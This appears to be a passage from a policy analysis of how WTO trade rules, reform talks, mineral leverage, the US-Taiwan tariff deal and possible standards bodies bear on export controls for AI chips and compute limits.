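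The idea suits tariffs better than chip controls. If a tariff keeps out $10 billion of a country's steel, that country can keep out $10 billion of the other side's goods. A chip control first reduces the exporting state's own sales. The buyer loses whatever it would have done with the chips, which could be worth far more than their price, or have negative value if the training run would have ended in disaster. A panel would have great trouble estimating that loss.

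The proposal would also favour the wrong kind of limit. Version A restricts one rival, so only that rival could retaliate. Every country whose buyers got fewer chips under version B could retaliate, including allies, even though version B does most to prevent accidents.

A government could avoid retaliation by relying on Article XX(b), the exception for life and health, because the proposal does not change how panels review that exception. This might be sensible. A state willing to show its evidence and treat all countries alike could defend its limit before a panel and face no retaliation if it won, while a state that wanted to keep its reasons secret would have to accept retaliation. But the right to retaliate is worth little to a small country, since few exporters of AI chips would notice if it raised its tariffs.

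### A year of reform talks

In June 2022 ministers promised a fully working dispute system by 2024, but they missed that deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), kept by two long-standing WTO watchers, finds that positions have moved closer only on helping developing countries to use the system, and reports no progress on that issue since December 2024.

The talks continued on 27 October 2026, when members discussed making panel reports final, with no appeal. That would stop losing states from blocking rulings. But the first three people to interpret the military-supply clause, which covers goods traded to supply armed forces, would then make the final decision on its meaning in that dispute. The European Union said the panel's ruling in the tax-credits case showed why appeals are needed.

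Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March 2026 and spent a day discussing reform without a meaningful result. According to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), almost the only substantive decision before them was whether to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloads. They could not agree, and the ban, which members had renewed since 1998, has lapsed. Cameroon later complained that most ministers go home after two days, before decision-making begins. In *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026), Barloon, the American ambassador, took the result as evidence that the WTO could not deal with many of the important trade issues of the day.

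The General Council, where all members sit between ministerial conferences, met on 5 and 6 October. It made no concrete decisions on reform or on the lapsed ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Several small delegations complained that they could not keep up with the number of meetings, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) describes. The United States repeated that it wants to change the most-favoured-nation rule.

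Many developing countries object to the direction of the talks. They want development at the centre, and some distrust plurilateral agreements, which only some members join. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has nothing good to say about such agreements, although two thirds of its members have joined one on investment. India has asked for safeguards on plurilateral agreements. The WTO's account of the October talks (2026) reports that members still disagreed about whether to reopen existing rules. Later that month, Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) described many ideas but little prospect of agreement so far.

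A WTO rule on compute is still possible, but the 166 member governments are very unlikely to reach consensus on a subject as contentious as AI chips while they cannot agree on duties on downloads.

### Minerals and other leverage

The strongest outside pressure on the American chip controls has come from China's control of minerals. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. These minerals are used in chips, radar and night-vision equipment, and China produces most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced a licence requirement for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. The rule resembled the American one on foreign goods made with American technology.

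After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new rare earth rule for a year, and in exchange the United States paused its rule on companies half owned by listed ones.

WTO members have promised not to retaliate without permission, so a government in China's position has good reason to call a retaliatory mineral ban a security measure. Maruyama and Wolff list China's response to the American technology controls as retaliation that China does not call retaliation. Mineral and chip bans aimed at one country breach the same GATT articles. Either government could say it was keeping goods from the other's armed forces, so neither has much reason to ask a panel to read the security defence strictly.

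This kind of bargaining works faster than litigation. China's WTO complaint had produced no panel more than three years after filing, while the mineral controls helped change an American rule within weeks. But the pressure did not stop the United States from restricting rented compute in November 2026.

Pressure through mineral bans also works regardless of the reason for a restriction. A limit that prevented accidents and applied equally at home would be as vulnerable to a mineral ban as one meant to protect a commercial lead. A country with no scarce minerals would get nothing, however unfairly it was treated. And once a government has eased one chip rule in return for rare earths, AI developers may reasonably expect it to trade away the next.

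Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, expects this sort of policy to reduce trust between countries. She says that export controls on AI chips could breach trade rules against discrimination, and suggests that one might call American policy towards China "beggar thy neighbour", meaning it benefits one country at another's expense. The description fits version A fairly well but fits version B badly, because under B the exporting state's own developers would face the same cap. Any safety limit that depends on inspection needs trust, because a government that regards the limit as an attack on its industry will not let inspectors in.

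### Taiwan and the use of tariffs

The United States has also used access to its market to spread its controls. Under an agreement signed in February 2026, it cut its extra tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, and Taiwan agreed to lower trade barriers. Taiwanese firms promised to invest at least $250 billion. The agreement also has provisions on aligning export controls, and Yee (2026) asks in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* what "alignment" requires.

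Taiwan's lead in advanced chips makes these provisions important. In January 2025 the United States had tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, after chips made by Taiwan's TSMC reached Huawei, a Chinese company under American restrictions. Yee recounts that in August 2026 the chair of a House committee was still asking for confirmation that the rule was in force. Taiwan will find it hard to keep a promise to align with American rules if officials in Washington have to ask which ones apply.

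A deal of this kind could bring the main producer into an AI-safety limit within months and offer it something in return, which the WTO currently cannot do. Three or four such agreements would cover most of the supply of advanced chips. But Taiwan would be aligning with whatever controls the United States had at the time. If those controls are aimed at China, Taiwan's will be too, and a later US administration could drop a safety condition without consulting anyone.

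Such agreements also do not solve the legal problem. A Taiwanese export restriction would still need an exception under the GATT, whatever Taiwan had promised the United States. The tariff cut is legally doubtful too, because a rate that varies by country breaches the most-favoured-nation rule unless an exception covers it. This may be partly why the United States wants to change the rule.

### What the committees could do

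Outside disputes, the WTO works mostly through committees, where members report their measures and question one another. The Committee on Market Access receives regular notifications of members' export restrictions. For AI hardware, it could ask members for the compute threshold above which an exporter needs a licence, the number of applications from each country, the share refused and the average wait. These figures would show unequal treatment better than the text of a regulation does, without disclosing how a chip works.

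The obstacle is that no one can make a member answer. In *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States concludes that decades of raising concerns in committees have not succeeded, and notes that other members did not welcome its proposal for "administrative measures", in effect mild penalties for failing to notify. The complaint has merit, though the United States' own notifications appear to have left out the chip controls. Even routine work has suffered. In May 2026, members could not agree on chairs for 15 bodies under the Goods Council, including those on market access and technical barriers, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms* (2026).

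Technical standards are a more promising subject. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and lists national security and human safety among the legitimate aims of such rules. If a standards body agreed on how to build compute meters into chips, a government that required such meters in chips sold domestically would start with a presumption in its favour.

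That presumption would cover only whether the rule is an unnecessary obstacle to trade under that agreement, so an export licence would still need a defence under the GATT. Unlike a meter, which is a feature of the product, a cap on training runs concerns how the owner uses the product. The WTO also doesn't write standards, so engineers would have to agree on the meter elsewhere.

### Agreements among willing members

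WTO members who cannot persuade everyone can make an agreement among themselves. The most successful example, the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, already covers chips. Under it, a group of members abolished their tariffs on computers, semiconductors and related goods. They wrote the cuts into their own tariff commitments, which required no consensus. The cuts apply to imports from all WTO members, so those outside the agreement had no reason to complain.

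An agreement to limit compute would give outsiders less than they have now, so its members would need a waiver or an exception. They could use the 1996 method only for the parts that take nothing away from outsiders, such as a common form for reporting chip sales or a promise to decide on licences within a fixed time.

Adding a plurilateral agreement to the WTO's rulebook takes a consensus, which even a fairly harmless agreement can fail to get. On 28 March 2026, 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade adopted rules on electronic commerce, according to their announcement, reprinted in eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). They did not have a consensus, so they chose to apply the agreement among themselves in the meantime. It takes effect after 45 of them have accepted it, according to PortCalls' *WTO members adopt e-commerce rules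 pathway*.

India and Pakistan questioned the arrangement in July, and the EU (2026) defended it. In October the United States objected that the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as depositary, the official who keeps the agreement's documents. Since members have argued over who may store the text of a digital trade agreement, the founders of a compute agreement should expect a long fight over giving the WTO any part in running it.

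### Expertise, secrecy and inspection

The WTO's tools compare with the needs of an AI hardware agreement roughly as follows:

| Need | What the WTO has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which limits exist | Notifications and questions in committee | A way to make members report |
| Setting a compute threshold | Rules that favour international standards | Engineers who could write or revise one |
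| Judging whether a system is dangerous | Panels that can consult outside experts | Permanent staff who test AI systems |
| Protecting secrets | A right to withhold security information | A way to check what a member has withheld |
| Checking that members comply | Members' own reports and one another's questions | Inspectors with a right to enter data centres |

Secrecy and inspection are the hardest features to add to the WTO. An agreement on compute would require information about where large clusters are and what their owners are doing with them. A government might share that with a few inspectors bound to secrecy, but it is unlikely to share it with a committee of 166 members that includes its rivals. GATT Article XXI(a) lets it withhold the information. That is tolerable in trade policy because other countries can usually see a tariff or a ban at the border, but they can't observe a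 training run that way.

The WTO has relied on other organisations before for expertise it lacks. Its agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health names three outside bodies, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards. If a member's rule conforms to these bodies' standards, WTO law deems it necessary to protect life or health and presumes it consistent with the GATT. Trade lawyers don't have to repeat the scientific work done at those bodies.

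The same division of labour would suit AI hardware. A separate body could set the compute threshold, revise it as algorithms improve, and send inspectors who report only to it. The WTO would then presume that a licence following those standards was lawful. The three bodies set standards but do not inspect laboratories, so inspections would need a different model, such as the one for chemical weapons. Governments would also have to trust the AI body more than they trust each other, and the United States and China would both have to accept its threshold.

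Writing such a presumption into WTO law would require an amendment, which looks out of reach at present. Without one, an exporting state defending a chip limit under Article XX(b) could still give the panel the body's findings as evidence that the danger was real and the threshold reasonable. Those findings would be stronger evidence than the state's own claims.
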